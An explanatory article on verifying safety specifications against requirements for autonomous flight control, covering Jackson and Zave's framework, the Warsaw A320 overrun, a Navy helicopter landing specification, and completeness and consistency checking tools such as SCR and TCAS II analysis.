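# Checking a Safety Specification Against Its Requirements for Autonomous Flight Control

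## Requirements, specifications and what it means for one to satisfy the other

A safety specification for autonomous flight control states precisely what an aircraft's control logic may and may not do when no pilot makes the decisions. Engineers derive it from safety requirements, which are statements about the aircraft in the world, such as "never land on an obstacle". Checking the specification against its requirements means showing that any control logic that follows the specification will also meet the requirements. Engineers can do this before anyone writes the flight software. They use techniques from formal methods, which are mathematical ways of describing a system and proving things about it.

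Aviation authorities have traditionally judged the aircraft and the pilot separately. According to *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (Costello and Xu, 2021), engineers in the United States Navy clear an aircraft as safe in the hands of a qualified pilot, while a commanding officer decides whether a pilot's judgement can be trusted when things go wrong. Neither process covers a component that chooses where to land, and no approved process for certifying one existed when the paper was written. The paper's test case was a Navy helicopter that picks its own landing spot.

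### The machine and the world around it

Engineers often use "requirement" and "specification" interchangeably. The software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed a more precise usage in a series of papers in the 1990s. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had settled such basic matters.

The definitions of requirement and specification start from a distinction between the machine, which is the computer and program that engineers will build, and the environment, which is the part of the world that the machine affects. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, includes the pilot, the airframe and engines, the atmosphere, the landing gear and the runway in the environment of an avionics system. A requirement is a condition on the environment, and a customer can state it without mentioning the computer. A specification is narrower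 because it concerns only the events and states that the machine and environment share, which in practice are incoming sensor signals and outgoing commands.

Thrust reversers make a small example. They redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing, and nobody wants them to open in the air. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of university course slides, set out a version that goes back to Jackson:

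- Requirement R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- Assumption D1: the aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- Assumption D2: the wheel sensor sends pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- Specification S: the controller makes reverse thrust available if and only if it receives pulses.

The program is the code that reads the pulses and releases the lock. Certification evidence is whatever an official uses to decide whether the aircraft may fly. For the reversers, that might include the argument from S to R, records of landing trials and results of software tests. Costello and Xu note that such evidence can range from an expert's opinion to a detailed engineering analysis.

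R cannot serve as a specification because the controller cannot directly detect that the aircraft is moving on the runway. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives three rules for specifications. A specification must mention only things the machine shares with the environment, constrain only things the machine controls, and state its conditions in terms of what has already happened, since a program cannot use information about the future. S satisfies all three rules.

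### The satisfaction relation

What connects the pieces is a claim that engineers usually write as

D, S ⊢ R

where D stands for all the assumptions together and the symbol ⊢ means "entails". If the assumptions are true of the world and the machine meets the specification, then the requirement holds. For the reversers the deduction takes three steps. By S, reverse thrust is available exactly when pulses arrive. By D2, pulses arrive exactly when the wheels turn. By D1, the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Put end to end, these give R.

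Jackson, who writes E for the environment where others write D, insists that this is an entailment and not merely an implication. The difference matters in practice. Suppose an engineer writes down D2 and S but forgets D1. At an airfield where the runway is always dry, the statement "if D2 and S hold, then R holds" may well be true, because the wheels there always turn when the aircraft rolls. But nobody can deduce R from D2 and S alone. Entailment requires every fact the argument uses to appear in D, where somebody can inspect it.

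In *From Worlds to Machines*, a survey of Jackson's work, van Lamsweerde adds the condition that the specification, assumptions and known facts must be consistent with one another. In ordinary logic, contradictory statements entail anything, so an engineer who has assumed two incompatible things can "prove" any requirement.

Deriving S from R often makes S stricter than R. Jackson and Zave's example is a zoo turnstile with a coin slot, where the requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The controller cannot sense an entry or force anyone to pay, but it can sense a visitor's first push on the barrier and lock the barrier against the next push. Since every entry follows a push, the specification keeps pushes from exceeding coins. The time limit for locking depends on the environment. Hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows,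 and at least 10 more before the next push, so the controller has up to 760 milliseconds after a push to lock the barrier. If the damper wears out, that may be too long, and a visitor can enter without paying even though the controller meets its specification.

### When the specification holds and the requirement fails

On a wet runway, the aircraft's tyres may ride up on a film of water and slide without turning, which pilots call aquaplaning or hydroplaning. The aircraft is then moving on the runway, but its wheels are not turning, so no pulses arrive and the controller withholds reverse thrust. S is true because the controller did what it should do without pulses. D2 is also true, but D1 is false, and R fails as a result. Testing the code against S would never reveal the problem, because the code satisfies S.

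Textbooks commonly attach this story to a real accident, the overrun of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, in which two people died. Van Lamsweerde writes only that the accident "might have resulted" from the false assumption about turning wheels. The aircraft's actual logic was different, according to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994). The reversers worked only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each leg. The ground spoilers, panels on the wing that destroy lift, needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left leg touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, and the spoilers and reversers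 started to work only then.

So the real system relied on an assumption closer to "an aircraft that has landed presses down on both legs". Keeping the reversers shut in the air depends on one half of that sort of "if and only if", that if both legs carry load, the aircraft is on the ground. Nothing in the commission's account suggests that this half failed. Having the reversers ready after landing depends on the converse, that if the aircraft is on the ground, both legs carry load. This was doubtful at best for nine seconds.

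That is doubtful, because it is unclear whether the aircraft had landed. One leg had touched, the wings still carried much of the weight, and the crew apparently believed that both legs were down. Jackson's remedy is what he calls a designation, a written rule for recognising what a formal term stands for in the world. Without one, "on the runway" can mean contact by any wheel to the person who writes the requirement and weight on both legs to the person who writes the specification. He gives another example from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open, because the indicator reported the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve and not the valve's position.

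The braking logic was only part of the explanation for the Warsaw accident. According to the annotated *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the crew approached about 20 knots faster than the recommended speed for the aircraft's weight, with a tailwind beyond the permitted limit, and tried to brake when they could have gone around for another attempt. The investigators also calculated that, at that ground speed and on that much standing water, the aircraft needed more runway than it had. The accident is good evidence that a system can follow its logic and still fail to do what people want, but these other factors make it hard to conclude that a better specification would have prevented the accident.

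Godfrey and colleagues list three options when D, S ⊢ R cannot be shown: strengthen the specification, strengthen the assumptions, or weaken the requirement. Strengthening the assumptions is the dangerous option, because an engineer can always complete the proof on paper by adding "the runway is dry" to D. Van Lamsweerde therefore recommends negating each doubtful assumption and looking for circumstances that would make the negation true. In his example, a car releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver wants to start driving, but on a hot day the air conditioner also speeds up the engine.

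### Verification and validation

Three different activities go by the name of checking, and a success in one says little about the others.

Verifying a specification against its requirements means establishing D, S ⊢ R. It is a matter of logic, and it needs no program.

Verifying code against a specification S means showing that the program satisfies S, without reference to the environment. Jackson points out that programmers can do this work without knowing the customer's requirement or anything about runways, which makes a specification a useful boundary between two kinds of expertise. He gives the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine as an example of failure on the programmers' side of the boundary, caused by straightforward programming errors.

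Validation is the question of whether R is what people need and whether D is true, and no proof can settle it. Godfrey and colleagues distinguish proving things about a model, which is mathematics, from showing that the model is correct, which takes observation. Validation depends on people who know the field. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a literature survey, makes this point about software projects generally. Costello and Xu interviewed senior naval officers who qualify helicopter commanders, derived requirements from what they learned, and later showed the officers the resulting protocol, a set of rules for the helicopter's actions. All four officers judged it an adequate model of a qualified commander's behaviour, provided that the assumptions were valid. Those assumptions are D, and the officers' approval does not show that they are true.

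The main reason to do the first of these checks before coding is to save money. Siu, Moitra and colleagues (2017), in *Flight Critical Software and Systems Development Using ASSERT™*, a paper from General Electric, report that as many as 35% of faults are introduced during requirements work, but only 1% are found then. By the end of coding and unit testing, 90% of faults have been introduced and 19.5% have been found. A repair costs 6.5 times as much during coding as it would have at the start, and 40 to 110 times as much during system and acceptance testing. These figures deserve some caution because Siu and colleagues took them from an earlier source, they describe software development in general rather than avionics, and General Electric was presenting a tool that finds faults in requirements. The exact percentages may not apply to a flight control project. Costello and Xu also found the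 general pattern of early mistakes and late discovery to be a common theme in research on certifying unmanned aircraft.

### The tools in brief

Most of the checks begin by describing the control logic as a *state machine*, which lists the conditions the system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A reverser controller might have two states, locked and released, with sensor signals and movements of the pilot's lever as events.

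An *invariant* is a statement that holds in every state the machine can reach, for example "the reversers are never released while both legs are unloaded". It is the simplest form of what computer scientists call a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. A liveness property is a statement that something good eventually happens.

*Temporal logic* is a formal language for such statements. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) explains that it adds operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. A common pattern is □(P → ◇Q), which means that whenever P happens, Q eventually happens. Let P be "the pilot selects reverse thrust after touchdown" and Q be "the reversers deploy". The landing at Warsaw satisfied this formula because the reversers did eventually deploy. Some versions of temporal logic attach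 a deadline to "eventually", which is essential for braking.

A *model checker* is a program that searches all states of a model for a violation of a stated property. If it finds one, it produces a *counterexample*, a sequence of events that shows an engineer how the property was broken. For example, the right leg touches down, the left leg stays up, the pilot selects reverse thrust, and the deadline passes. The checker can find this sequence only if the model allows one leg to touch down before the other. If the model represents landing as a single yes-or-no fact, the sequence does not exist and the check passes. Sogokon and colleagues note, about earlier work that checked an unmanned aircraft against the rules of the air, that such a result means nothing unless the model is faithful to the aircraft and the formulas are faithful to the rules.

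A *theorem prover* is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof and may help find the proof. It can handle statements about infinitely many cases, such as every possible load on a landing gear leg, which no search could check one by one, but it usually requires more human work. Costello and Xu used a theorem prover called PVS (Prototype Verification System) to examine their landing specification.

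### Automation, autonomy and behaviour nobody can predict

All modern aircraft have some automation, and authorities already know how to certify it. In Costello and Xu's usage, an automated system performs specific actions that its designers specified in advance, such as "maintain altitude", while an autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed it for or anticipated before it entered service. By this definition, the Navy's MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, is automated, even though it can land with nobody at the controls. If it loses its radio link, it flies to a preplanned point and lands there without evaluating the spot.

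They relate this to a second pair of terms, deterministic and nondeterministic. Behaviour is deterministic if known input conditions lead to known behaviour, and nondeterministic if nobody can determine the exact behaviour from those conditions. "Nondeterministic" can mean several different things, and which meaning is intended matters a good deal when someone tries to check a nondeterministic component.

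A specification does not have to fix what the machine does, so unpredictable behaviour does not by itself rule out D, S ⊢ R. Jackson reduces specifications to two basic forms. One requires the machine to cause an event within a given time whenever some condition is true, and the other requires it not to permit an event whenever some condition is true. The second form leaves the machine free to do anything else. Costello and Xu use this freedom in their decision engine, the onboard component that chooses what the aircraft does next. The engine may select any landing spot within a clearance envelope, a set of conditions with explicit limits, and it reverts to predetermined behaviour when it reaches a limit. An official can therefore learn what the helicopter will not do without knowing which spot it will choose.

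This helps only as far as the assumptions are sound, and the landing task depends heavily on them. Costello and Xu concede that their requirements may look like a simple decision tree, and that judgement calls a qualified commander would have to make are "embedded within the assumptions".

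## Writing a pilot's task as a specification that can be checked

The helicopter in Costello and Xu's test case has to land at unprepared sites. This can be as easy as landing in an open field beside a highway or as hard as landing between buildings in a city. Navy and Marine Corps crews already fly this mission in H-60 helicopters, with a qualified helicopter aircraft commander making the decisions. Writing a specification for the task first required finding out what a good commander does.

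### Learning what a commander does

Costello and Xu interviewed senior officers and followed several junior pilots through the qualification process. Costello also observed three of the oral boards that candidates must pass, according to his doctoral dissertation, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (2020). In a typical two-hour board, a junior officer asked questions with memorised answers, such as the oil pressure limits, and more senior officers then described difficult situations and asked what the candidate would do. One squadron commander liked a scenario with no right answer, a request to fly a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery.

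An engineer can write an oil pressure limit directly into a specification, but it is hard to see what they would write about the one-way mission. The squadron leaders expressed similar doubts to Costello. They said engineers could probably program a helicopter for simple tasks, but they hesitated to believe that it could replace a qualified commander when something unplanned happened.

Landing was a more promising task because the Navy already had a checklist for it, known as SWEEP. Trainees practise it over 17 training events and 36 flight hours. The letters stand for:

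- **Size and slope.** From about 200 feet up, the commander judges whether the helicopter will fit and which obstacles matter. The wind from the rotor will blow a tumbleweed away, but a tall bush under the aircraft can tip it over. On a slope, one side of the landing gear touches first and can become a pivot about which the helicopter rolls.
- **Wind.** A landing helicopter may tolerate a crosswind of only 5 to 10 knots, and the wind near the ground often shifts in ways that are difficult to anticipate from above.
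- **Elevation.** Engines perform worse at higher altitudes.
- **Escape route.** The commander picks a way out in case, for example, a vehicle or an animal enters the landing zone.
- **Power.** The commander compares the power available that day with the power needed to hover, both close to the ground and higher up.

The checklist lets crews use judgement. When a landing zone has no escape route, crews abandon some low-priority missions because the extra risk is not worth taking, which implies that they might go ahead with a more important one. Costello and Xu's specification does not include mission priority, so it rules out any landing zone without an escape route. This makes the specification stricter than human practice and much easier to check.

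Keeping to one task also helped. The FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, likewise says in its framework for aircraft automation that designers automate particular tasks rather than whole aircraft, and that a broad term like "autonomous aircraft" does not help define requirements. A large task such as navigation may first need to be broken into smaller ones.

### Seven states and ten transitions

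Costello and Xu wrote the landing task as a state machine with seven states, A to G. Five of the states have two ways out, one for success and one for failure, which gives ten transitions.

| State | What the decision engine does | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Initial/reset | Compares the fuel on board with bingo fuel, the amount needed to return to a safe landing field | B | G |
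| B. SWEEP check | Selects a possible landing zone and evaluates it | C | A |
| C. Build ingress route | Plans a route to a hover point over the landing zone | D | A |
| D. Monitor ingress | Keeps checking SWEEP on the way to the hover point | E | A |
| E. Hover to landing | Keeps checking SWEEP down to touchdown | F | A |
| F. Safe on deck | Has completed the task | – | – |
| G. Return to base | Goes back for more fuel | – | – |

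Suppose a deer wanders into the landing zone while the helicopter is descending in state E. SWEEP becomes invalid, so the helicopter flies its escape route back to the starting point and re-enters state A. If it still has enough fuel, it looks for another landing zone. It repeats this until it lands or has to return to base.

Writing the task this way makes some gaps easy to see. The decision engine compares the helicopter's fuel with the bingo figure only in state A. In state C it checks that the remaining fuel will cover the route in, but no transition out of D or E depends on fuel. The specification therefore allows the helicopter to continue its approach after dropping below bingo fuel.

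Engineers still use this form for newer kinds of aircraft control. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) starts from written requirements for a drone that responds to people's requests. One requirement is that a low-confidence request must never start a manoeuvre. The paper turns the requirements into a state machine for the whole system and a separate contract for each manoeuvre, so an engineer can trace the controller's behaviour back to a safety requirement.

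### Eight assessments

A programmer cannot do much with "SWEEP is valid". Costello and Xu therefore break the evaluation of a landing zone into eight assessments, each of which it either passes or fails. The numbers are for a deliberately limited version of what an H-60 can do:

1. **Size:** a circle 75 feet in diameter.
2. **Slope:** no more than 5 degrees fore and aft, and 2 degrees to either side.
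3. **Obstruction:** nothing inside the circle that would hinder a safe landing.
4. **Wind:** a headwind of 2 to 20 knots and a crosswind of less than 5 knots.
5. **Power margin:** 10% more power than needed, all the way to landing.
6. **Elevation:** below 3,000 feet above mean sea level.
7. **Ingress:** a valid route from the starting point to the hover point.
8. **Escape route:** a valid way back to the starting point from along the ingress route.

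A landing zone has to pass all eight, so only one of the 256 possible combinations of results is acceptable. Costello and Xu assume these limits without deriving them, so the figures still need to be tested.

The assessments of size, slope, wind, power and elevation have numbers that a computer can compare with a measurement. The obstruction assessment has none. It relies on the words "hinder a safe landing", which still need a designation of the kind Jackson recommends, a written rule for telling a tumbleweed from a bush.

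The order of the steps is also a problem. The eighth assessment depends on the ingress route, but the state machine evaluates SWEEP, including the escape route, in state B and plans the ingress route only in state C. A programmer would have to resolve this before writing any code.

### The clearance envelope

Together, the limits define the clearance envelope within which the decision engine may choose for itself. Costello and Xu illustrate this with an empty American football field at sea level on a calm day. (A calm day would actually fail the wind assessment, which requires at least 2 knots of headwind.) The goalposts obstruct both ends of the field, but anywhere between the 15-yard lines should be suitable. Many spots there pass every assessment, and nobody can predict from the input conditions which one the helicopter will pick, so an official who clears it to land is approving all of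 them.

The decision engine has this freedom only within the envelope. If the wind exceeds its limit during the approach, the engine must abandon the approach and go to a predetermined point, however large the field is. This works only if the engine recognises that it has reached a limit, which the assumptions address.

### How assumptions become requirements

Costello and Xu track the landing with nine variables. Each is unknown until the decision engine completes the relevant step, and then becomes true or false. Each also depends on an assumption in the specification.

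| Variable | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Above bingo fuel | The fuel system works and the decision engine can measure the fuel accurately |
| Suitable size and slope | The programmed limits are right, and the decision engine can tell threatening obstacles from harmless ones |
| Wind within limits | The programmed headwind and crosswind limits are right |
| Valid elevation data | The decision engine can work out its altitude from its satellite, inertial and air-pressure instruments |
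| Valid escape route | The software contains properly defined safety limits |
| Favourable power margin | The software contains a properly defined margin |
| Valid ingress route | The software contains the aircraft's flight limits |
| SWEEP valid to the hover point | The decision engine can monitor the landing zone continuously on the way in |
| SWEEP valid from hover to landing | The decision engine can keep monitoring it through touchdown |

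All nine also assume that the sensors give an adequate picture of the surroundings and that neither weather nor a malfunction has degraded it too far.

As Costello and Xu write, "Top-level assumptions become lower requirements." In the notation D, S ⊢ R, an engineer takes one of these assumptions out of D and makes it the requirement R for some smaller part of the aircraft, which then needs its own specification and assumptions.

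For example, the top-level specification assumes that the decision engine knows the wind at the landing spot. One level down, this assumption becomes a requirement on whatever part of the aircraft estimates the wind. Costello describes how an experimental decision engine called TALOS (Tactical Aerial Logistics System) estimated the wind on a UH-1 helicopter by comparing the control inputs with the aircraft's drift over the ground. TALOS updated its estimate down to 50 feet and used the last value for the rest of the approach, so the requirement holds only if the wind below 50 feet is close enough to the wind at 50 feet. But according to the description of SWEEP, wind tends to shift greatly near the ground. The original assumption sounded harmless, but refining it by one level produced a version that an engineer could doubt and check by measurement.

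The handling of slope is more reassuring. TALOS estimated slope only roughly, much as a pilot would, but it applied stricter limits than the aircraft's real ones, which left some room for error.

Somebody has to repeat this for every row of the table, which Costello and Xu did not do. They write that validating all the assumptions would need more explicit definitions than true-or-false variables and was beyond the scope of their research. This also applies to their PVS model.

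### Other sources of requirements

Interviews with experts capture what trusted practitioners do, including things that no regulation mentions, but the result depends on a few people and on what they manage to put into words. Starting from a discipline that pilots have already written down can reduce this dependence. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) uses crew resource management, the established practice for sharing information and decisions in a cockpit, to write requirements for an automated assistant in an air taxi. For example, the assistant should not switch to another sensor if the pilot disagrees that the one in use is unreliable.

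The Rules of the Air, which pilots in British airspace must obey, are a more authoritative source of requirements than any interview. Webster, Fisher and colleagues used them as requirements for an unmanned aircraft in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. A regulator has already approved the rules and holds human pilots to them, so showing that a machine follows them is useful evidence. But the rules run to about 15,000 words and are imprecise and ambiguous, and Sogokon and colleagues doubt that formalising all of them would be practical.

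Webster and colleagues chose three rules. An aircraft that meets another head-on and risks a collision must turn right. An aircraft near an aerodrome must make its turns to the left unless told otherwise. No aircraft may taxi without permission. The two turning rules can conflict when aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome. Pilots also recognise an unwritten exception, which they call airmanship. If the oncoming aircraft is clearly starting to turn to its own left, a sensible pilot turns left as well, because turning right would make a collision much more likely. An engineer working from a rulebook therefore still has to write down this kind of judgement, because the rulebook covers only the cases its writers thought worth stating.

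Airworthiness regulations are closer to what a certification official will eventually ask about, but many of them refer to a pilot, which makes them hard to apply to an aircraft without one. The standards organisation ASTM has published a white paper on such rules in Part 23, the American design standards for smaller aeroplanes. According to AVweb's *ASTM Publishes White Paper On UAS Airworthiness Standards*, the approach is to identify the safety intent behind each rule and show that automation can fulfil it. But ASTM limits the paper to aircraft design and leaves out rules about operations and personnel certification, where one would expect to find the choice of a landing spot.

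Hazard analysis begins with what could go wrong. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers map out what controls what, then work out how each control action could be unsafe. For example, the command for the helicopter to abandon a landing might come too late or not at all. This analysis would probably have exposed the missing fuel check during the approach. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) describes the method as good at finding requirements that older techniques can miss. But for something as complex as helicopter operation, it can produce up to a few thousand requirements, and engineers lack good ways to decide which matter most.

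Requirements from a hazard analysis also need more work before anyone can check them. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, turned 146 such requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed into 117 distinct formal ones. They kept the original labels so that anyone can trace each formal requirement to its hazard. Some of the originals used words like "timely" and "high accuracy", for which an expert who had run dressing experiments supplied numbers. Depending on the requirement, "timely" became 30 seconds or five ticks of the system's clock. Clarifying the requirements took only about ten hours of discussion with this expert over ten weeks, though a helicopter would surely need more.

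### Why judgement is harder to write down than a distance

Costello and Xu say that most work on certifying autonomy concerns "black and white" regulations, such as the separation aircraft must keep to avoid a collision. They treat landing separately because it needs a pilot's judgement. But separation rules can also require judgement. American rules require pilots to pass "well clear" of other aircraft without specifying a distance, and Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes (2011), in *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation*, think the vagueness was probably intentional, to leave room for judgement.

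Weibel and colleagues replaced this judgement with a calculation. They defined a near collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Using a model of air traffic built from a year of radar data, they generated ten million encounters in which neither aircraft tried to avoid the other, and worked out how often an aircraft in a given position went on to have a near collision. For an aircraft 4,000 feet straight ahead at the same altitude, the probability was 10%. It fell to 5% at about 8,000 feet, or roughly 45 seconds before the closest approach. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, but the boundary can then be calculated from the data.

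This worked because there was one bad outcome to count, it depended mostly on the relative positions and movements of two aircraft, and radar had recorded plenty of examples. A landing can go wrong in many more ways, and Costello and Xu had no data about bushes comparable to a year of radar recordings.

The factors in a landing also affect one another. The Navy's procedures set a slope limit that varies with the helicopter's configuration and the conditions, whereas the specification uses one pair of slope figures for every landing. Fixed limits are easy to check, and if they are cautious enough, their main drawback is that the helicopter will reject some places where a good pilot would land. The more serious possibility is that a landing zone passes all eight assessments, each by a small margin, but a good pilot would refuse it because of the combination.

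## Checking that every situation has exactly one outcome

Engineers often write control logic as a table that pairs conditions with outcomes. Such a table is *complete* if every possible situation has an outcome, and *consistent* if no situation has two different outcomes. A program can check both properties without any knowledge of helicopters, and the checks take little effort, so it makes sense to run them early.

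### The two tests

Suppose a table has n outcomes, and each outcome applies when its condition, c₁ to cₙ, is true. The table is complete if

c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ

is true in every possible situation, where ∨ means "or". It is consistent if

cᵢ ∧ cⱼ

is false in every possible situation for each pair of different outcomes, where ∧ means "and". This makes one completeness test and n(n−1)/2 consistency tests.

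State A of the landing specification has two conditions in Costello and Xu's list of transitions: the helicopter starts looking for a landing zone if it is "above bingo fuel" and returns to base if it is "below bingo fuel". No amount of fuel is both above and below the bingo figure, so the conditions are consistent. But neither is true when the fuel exactly equals the bingo figure, so the list is incomplete if read literally. If the software stores fuel in whole pounds, the fuel will eventually equal that figure. An engineer should change only one condition to include it, because changing them to "at or above" and "at or below" would require the helicopter to search and return to base at the same time.

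A tool tests completeness by searching for a situation that makes every condition false, and consistency by searching for one that makes two conditions true. Any situation it finds is a counterexample.

*Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) describes a tool of this kind from the US Naval Research Laboratory. It checks tables written in SCR (Software Cost Reduction), a notation first developed for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft. The tool lists the errors, and when the user selects one, it displays the rows or entries that caused the error and a counterexample. For a gap, it also identifies the missing cases.

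One example is an emergency cooling system for a nuclear reactor. When the water pressure is too low, the system should add coolant unless an operator has overridden it. In the specification's table, the correct row for low pressure switches the coolant on if the system is "not overridden" and off if it is "overridden". A faulty version omits the "not", so both conditions are "overridden". If the operator has overridden the system, the table now gives two outcomes, requiring the coolant to be both on and off. If nobody has overridden it, the table gives no outcome, although this is the emergency the system exists to handle.

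SCR treats tables that list events, such as an operator turning a switch, differently. If no listed event occurs, the variable keeps its old value, so there are no gaps to find. This keeps the tables short, but the tool cannot detect an event that the engineer forgot to list. The consistency test for events also assumes that only one input changes at a time, but in flight the wind could exceed its limit at the moment the helicopter reaches its hover point.

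### The 256 combinations

Costello and Xu write each of the 256 possible combinations of results from the eight landing assessments as a string of ones and zeros, with 1 for a pass. A landing zone that fails only the wind assessment has the string 11101111, and one that fails only the obstruction and power margin assessments has 11010111. Only 11111111, a pass on all eight, permits a landing.

Let p stand for "the zone passes all eight". The engine may select the zone if p is true and must reject it if p is false. Since p is always either true or false, never both, the rule is complete and consistent whatever the limits on wind or slope are. Costello and Xu admit that their table of combinations "may seem a trivial contribution", but say the Navy's technical experts would use it as evidence when deciding whether to accept the risk.

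The result depends on how a programmer writes the rejection rule. If the rule is "reject the zone if all eight assessments fail", the 254 combinations in which some assessments pass and others fail have no outcome.

The check also depends on every assessment returning a pass or a fail. If dust prevents the sensors from measuring the slope, that assessment returns neither. Adding "unknown" as a third possible result gives 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, 6,305 of which are missing from the list of 256. The rule "select the zone if all eight pass, otherwise reject it" still handles them safely by rejecting the zone. The rule "reject the zone if any assessment fails" is equivalent when pass and fail are the only possible results, but it has no outcome for a zone with seven passes and an unknown slope. Costello and Xu avoid the problem by assuming that the sensors give an adequate picture.

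### When two different columns both apply

Costello and Xu check the wider landing procedure with an *operational procedure table*, in which each cell is 1, 0, U (unknown) or N/A (not applicable). To support their argument, they cite Hoover, Guaspari and Humenn (1996), *Applications of Formal Methods to Specification and Safety of Avionics Software*, a NASA report on decision tables. Each column of a decision table usually represents a scenario and its action, and the cells in that column give the values of the variables.

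They argue that the table is consistent because no two columns have the same cell values. This works if every cell is 1 or 0. Two different columns must then disagree about some variable, and no variable can be both true and false. But it can fail when a cell may be N/A, as in this invented example:

| Variable | Continue descent | Abort |
|---|---|---|
| Wind within limits | 1 | N/A |
| Escape route valid | N/A | 0 |

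Both columns apply if the wind is within limits and a truck has blocked the escape route, even though the columns differ in every cell. The helicopter should then both continue and abort.

Any two columns with different actions must also require incompatible values for at least one variable, such as 1 in one column and 0 in the other, so that no situation can match both. If they don't, and the variables can vary independently, an engineer can construct a situation that matches both by taking each value from whichever column specifies it. In the example, changing the N/A under "Continue descent" to 1 removes the overlap. The table still needs another column for aborting when the escape route is valid but the wind is too strong, because neither existing column covers that case.

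"Unknown" (U) can cause the same trouble as N/A if it means "could be either". If it means "not yet evaluated", as in Costello and Xu's procedure, the software can test for it as a third value, which is incompatible with both 1 and 0. *Proving the Shalls* (Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl, 2003) describes a flight guidance system, which computes the pitch and roll commands that steer an aircraft. One input could be true, false or undefined, so the requirements written in logic had to compare it explicitly with "true", because "not true" covers undefined as well as false.

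Costello and Xu argue that the table is complete because it lists all possible combinations and no two columns are equal. The second claim does not help show completeness, since a table can have many different columns and still leave out combinations. With yes-or-no variables, a column with k cells marked N/A covers 2ᵏ combinations. If no columns overlap, an engineer can check completeness by adding these numbers and comparing the total with the number of possible combinations.

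Nine columns are enough to cover all 256 combinations of results from the eight assessments. One column accepts a zone that passes everything, which covers one combination. Another rejects a zone that fails on size, whatever the other seven results are, and covers 128. A third rejects a zone that passes on size but fails on slope, and covers 64. Each of the remaining six columns rejects a zone that passes the earlier assessments but fails the next one, so the total is 1 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 256.

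The operational procedure table has nine variables with three values each, which gives 19,683 combinations. If the engine evaluates the variables strictly in order and stops at the first failure, only 19 of these can arise: ten in which everything evaluated so far has passed, and nine in which the latest result is a failure. A short table could list all 19, but it would be complete only if the software never evaluates a variable out of order.

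### The A-7 requirements

Heitmeyer and colleagues tried their tool on the requirements for the A-7's flight program, which had more than 16,000 lines of assembly code. They used a revised version of the requirements document, in which several errors from the original had already been corrected.

In the first experiment in *Consistency Checks for SCR-Style Requirements Specifications*, Heitmeyer and Labaw (1993) checked 36 tables with 98 rows in total. The tool reported 19 errors, of which 17 were real. All 17 were missing cases, spread over 11 tables. Nine concerned slewing, which means swinging a device round to point at something. The tables covered the situations before and after slewing but not during it. Three others arose because the revised document had divided steering towards a target into four phases instead of three, and nobody had updated the tables to match.

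The second experiment covered the three tables that govern how the program moves between its 48 modes. The tables have 700 rows, and one is more than 14 pages long. The tool compared rows that start from the same mode and lead to different ones, and found 57 overlaps. For example, if the Doppler radar came up at a latitude between 70 and 80 degrees, and certain other conditions held, the program could switch to either of two navigation modes. Of the 57 overlaps, 54 were in the table for weapons. Many of these came from the prose documents that engineers had partly used to write the table, so putting the requirements into a table had not removed the ambiguity.

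Heitmeyer and colleagues think a few of the 57 overlaps probably involve events that cannot happen, but they do not say how many. The overlaps are therefore not all confirmed errors, and the 17 missing cases are the more certain result.

### TCAS II and false alarms

TCAS II is a collision-avoidance system carried by all commercial aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats. Nancy Leveson's group at the University of California, Irvine, developed the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML) to specify it, and the FAA adopted the resulting specification as the official one. Each transition in an RSML specification has a table of conditions, and the transition can occur if all the conditions in at least one column hold.

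Mats Heimdahl and Leveson worked out how to check such a specification for completeness and consistency. A prototype tool tested whether every input had a response and whether any input could cause transitions to two different states. Heitmeyer and colleagues write that engineers applied the tool to large portions of the TCAS II specification and that it found errors an extensive manual review had missed. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, an experience report, explains that these checks reduce to deciding whether large logical expressions are tautologies, meaning they are true whatever values their variables take.

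This check is harder when the conditions involve arithmetic. For example, no numbers satisfy both "x − y > 1,200" and "x ≤ 1,200 + y", but a tool that treats each comparison as an independent yes-or-no variable will report that the two can overlap. If a report contains many such false alarms, engineers have to sort through them by hand and may miss real errors.

Two of the 19 errors in the first A-7 experiment were similar false alarms. They involved three values that described the combined settings of two input devices. The three values did not overlap and no others were possible, but the tool lacked this information, so the researchers had to confirm by hand that the tables were correct.

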